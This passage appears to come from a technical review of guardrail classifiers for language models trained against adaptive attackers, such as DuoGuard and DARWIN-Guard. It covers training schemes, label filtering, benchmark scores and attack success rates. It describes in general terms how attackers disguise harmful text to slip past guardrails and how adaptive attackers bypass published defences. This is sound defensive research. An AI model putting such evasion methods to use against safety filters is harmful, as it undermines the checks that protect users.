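This condition is demanding. The probabilities of all texts add up to 1, so with N possible texts, α is at most 1/N, and β must exceed 8N even with the most favourable γ and δ. With only 1,000 possible texts, β would have to exceed 8,000, whereas training used 0.01. At β = 8,000, a text whose correct label gets a probability of 1% becomes only 0.06% more likely than under p_ref. The proof therefore guarantees convergence only when the generator hardly adapts to the classifier. Training may still converge at a smaller β, but the theorem does not prove it. Like the earlier equilibrium theorems, it also does not cover gradient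 training of two networks.

*FORK* (2026) updated an attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each, and then tested every attacker against every guardrail. Averaged over the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 32.7% after two guardrail updates. Two further updates did not lower it, and it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each later attacker also did better than the one before it against the guardrail it had trained on, by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. These tests used the 65 training cases, so they do not measure performance on new ones.

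### Checking the labels of generated texts

DuoGuard's generator receives different instructions for safe and harmful starting texts, but it may not follow them. Deng and colleagues therefore use the original language model, without any adversarial training, to rate every generated text from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). They keep texts generated from safe starting texts only if they are rated 2 or lower, and texts generated from harmful ones only if they are rated 3 or higher. They also discard refusals and any text whose length differs from the starting text's by more than 200 characters.

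The ratings also affect the generator's training. A text that fools the classifier but has the wrong rating is never the preferred one in a pair, so training does not reward the generator for label changes that the rater notices.

Errors the rater misses are likely to accumulate in the training set, because the classifier trains only on generated texts whose assigned label differs from its prediction. Suppose 5% of 1,000 generated texts have the wrong label after filtering, and the classifier predicts the true label 90% of the time. Its predictions differ from 95 of the 950 correct labels and 45 of the 50 wrong ones, so 45 of the 140 texts added to the training data (32%) have the wrong label. Deng and colleagues report no human check of the generated labels, so the actual share is unknown.

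Other guardrails check or constrain their generated texts in different ways. *WARD* (2026), which protects AI agents that browse the web, uses a validator to check that each generated attack is plausible and still serves its malicious goal before testing it on the guardrail. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates harmful and harmless texts in pairs that share a style and vocabulary and differ only in intent, so that the classifier can't use style to predict the label. In *Fence* (2026), a discriminator judges only whether a generated text looks real, and its explanations help improve the generator's instructions. This makes the training data more realistic but does not reward the generator for finding the classifier's errors.

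### DuoGuard's scores

Deng and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags and the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The table compares DuoGuard with LlamaGuard 3, a guardrail 16 times its size, on six English test sets. The last column shows whether DuoGuard's starting data included the training half of the same dataset.

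| Test set | LlamaGuard 3 (8 billion) | DuoGuard (0.5 billion) | Same source in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.4 | 82.3 | no |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.0 | 70.8 | no |
| ToxicChat | 54.0 | 70.1 | yes |
| BeaverTails | 70.1 | 86.1 | yes |
| RTP-LX | 48.5 | 91.7 | no |
| XSafety | 40.5 | 48.5 | no |
| Average | 63.4 | 74.9 | |

Without RTP-LX, DuoGuard's average lead would fall from 11.5 points to 5.2. Deng and colleagues removed overlaps with the test data, but a classifier still benefits from training on texts collected and labelled in the same way as the test set, as with ToxicChat and BeaverTails. In German, DuoGuard averaged 71.9 and LlamaGuard 3 averaged 61.3. (Another table in the paper gives DuoGuard 73.9, but the six individual scores average 71.9.) DuoGuard took 16.5 milliseconds per text, compared with 58.9 for LlamaGuard 3.

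The generated data also helped other networks. A 1-billion-parameter classifier built on the same language model as the smallest LlamaGuard 3 averaged 75.7 in English, compared with 45.2 for that version of LlamaGuard 3. The two also differ in their original training data, so the gap does not measure the contribution of the generated texts alone.

German and Spanish scores rose most in the first round, when the generated texts still came from the original language model, which had not yet learned anything from the classifier. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from extra data in those languages and from keeping only misclassified texts. Deng and colleagues report no comparison with the same amount of data from an untrained generator, which would isolate the effect of training it.

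None of the six test sets involves an adversary who adapts to DuoGuard, so the scores correspond to clean accuracy for images. Deng and colleagues report no equivalent of robust accuracy.

### Guardrails trained against changing attackers, 2026

*CHILLGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Chinese text, follows DuoGuard's design most closely. It trains its classifier three times and its generator once in between. The generator trains on preference pairs that reflect both the classifier's errors and the quality of the generated text.

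The best-documented comparable guardrail is DARWIN-Guard. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained it against an attacker that changes as the guardrail improves. The attacker is a growing collection of ways to disguise a text, not a network trained by gradient steps. In each round, the guardrail trains on disguised texts and their originals, weighting the two losses equally.

Qi and colleagues disguise both harmful and harmless texts, because otherwise the guardrail could learn to flag anything that looked disguised. On JBB-Benign, a test set of harmless requests that guardrails often flag by mistake, the guardrail let through 80.0% of requests when both kinds of text were disguised in training, 59.0% when only harmful texts were disguised, and 25.0% when training included no harmless texts.

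DARWIN-Guard flagged 95.0% of harmful texts on average across nine test sets, compared with 89.0% for the best other guardrail. It let through nearly all harmless texts on six ordinary test sets, so it did not reach this figure by flagging everything. Qi and colleagues also trained versions with the same amount of data but different attackers:

| Training attacks | Harmful texts flagged |
|---|---|
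| fixed dataset from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| fresh attacks from a fixed attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| fresh attacks from a fixed attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| changing attacker without feedback from the current guardrail | 91.7% |
| changing attacker with feedback | 95.0% |

With the same 200 strategies, generating fresh attacks added 2.9 points over the fixed dataset, and letting the attacker adapt to the guardrail added another 2.5. Wang and Yu had also found that an attacker that kept learning was more useful than a fixed one.

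Qi and colleagues also tested coverage by keeping some families of attack out of training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% against an early version of the guardrail to 26% against the final one. It was 49% against a guardrail trained on a fixed collection of 50 strategies. Training against a changing attacker thus improved protection against unfamiliar attacks.

The amount of training data may affect how much a learned attacker helps. *REACT*, the method in *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), trains an attacker against a detector of machine-written text. In a test with 32 training examples, its detector reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a standard detector based on the RoBERTa language model. With 64 examples, the two detectors reached 99.8% and 99.4%.

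Developers who test their own guardrail can still miss attacks that a determined adversary would find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers, including humans, could bypass published language-model defences that had looked strong in their original tests.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) takes its training examples from production traffic instead of a simulated attacker. It looks for a guardrail's failures in that traffic, asks people to confirm a small number of them, and retrains the guardrail on the results. The guardrail can therefore learn from a new attack only after someone has used it and the system has detected the failure.
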